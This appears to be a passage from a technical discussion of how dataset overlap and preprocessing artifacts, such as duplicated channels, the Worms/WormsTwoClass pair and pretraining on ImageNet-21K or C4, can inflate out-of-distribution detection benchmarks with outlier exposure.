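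Separate datasets can still share traces of their preparation. The time-series benchmark stretches or compresses every outlier series to the length of the ordinary series, and repeats channels when an outlier dataset has too few. Real recordings seldom contain exact copies of a channel, so a network could learn to flag copies in the auxiliary data and then flag test outliers for the same reason, whatever the signals represent. This could happen in UEA but not in UCR, where every series has one channel. It might explain part of the larger gain on near outliers in UEA, though Lunardi and colleagues do not test this.

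Overlap between T and P has the opposite effect. Worms and WormsTwoClass, two datasets in the UCR archive, contain the same recordings of worm movement with different labels. The benchmark treats each as an outlier dataset for the other, so a detector that accepts 95% of one must accept about 95% of the other. If the near outliers for Worms are the five other motion datasets in UCR, this pair alone adds 19 percentage points to its average FPR95, regardless of the choice of A.

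Pretraining data can also overlap with test outliers. *Wrong Questions* compares 54 networks and finds that detection of ImageNet-OOD jumps among the most accurate ones, while their accuracy on ordinary images changes little. The best of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, so they had already learned from the supposedly unfamiliar classes. These detectors did not use outlier exposure, but a detector that applied it to such a network would start with the same advantage.

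Both kinds of overlap may have improved the summarisation results. C4 is broad enough to contain news articles and forum posts like those in the test sets. PEGASUS, the language model in that experiment, also learned from C4 and a large collection of news articles before training on XSUM. Repeating the experiment after removing any test-set passages from C4 would show how much of the drop from 4.67% to 0.11% depends on overlap.

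The density ratio bound accounts for direct overlap between A and T. If test outliers make up a share s of the auxiliary set, w is at most 1/s. Overlap with pretraining data affects the bound only by changing the features, which in turn affect w_φ and the lowest R_A that a detector can reach. The ratio between A and T in the input space stays the same.
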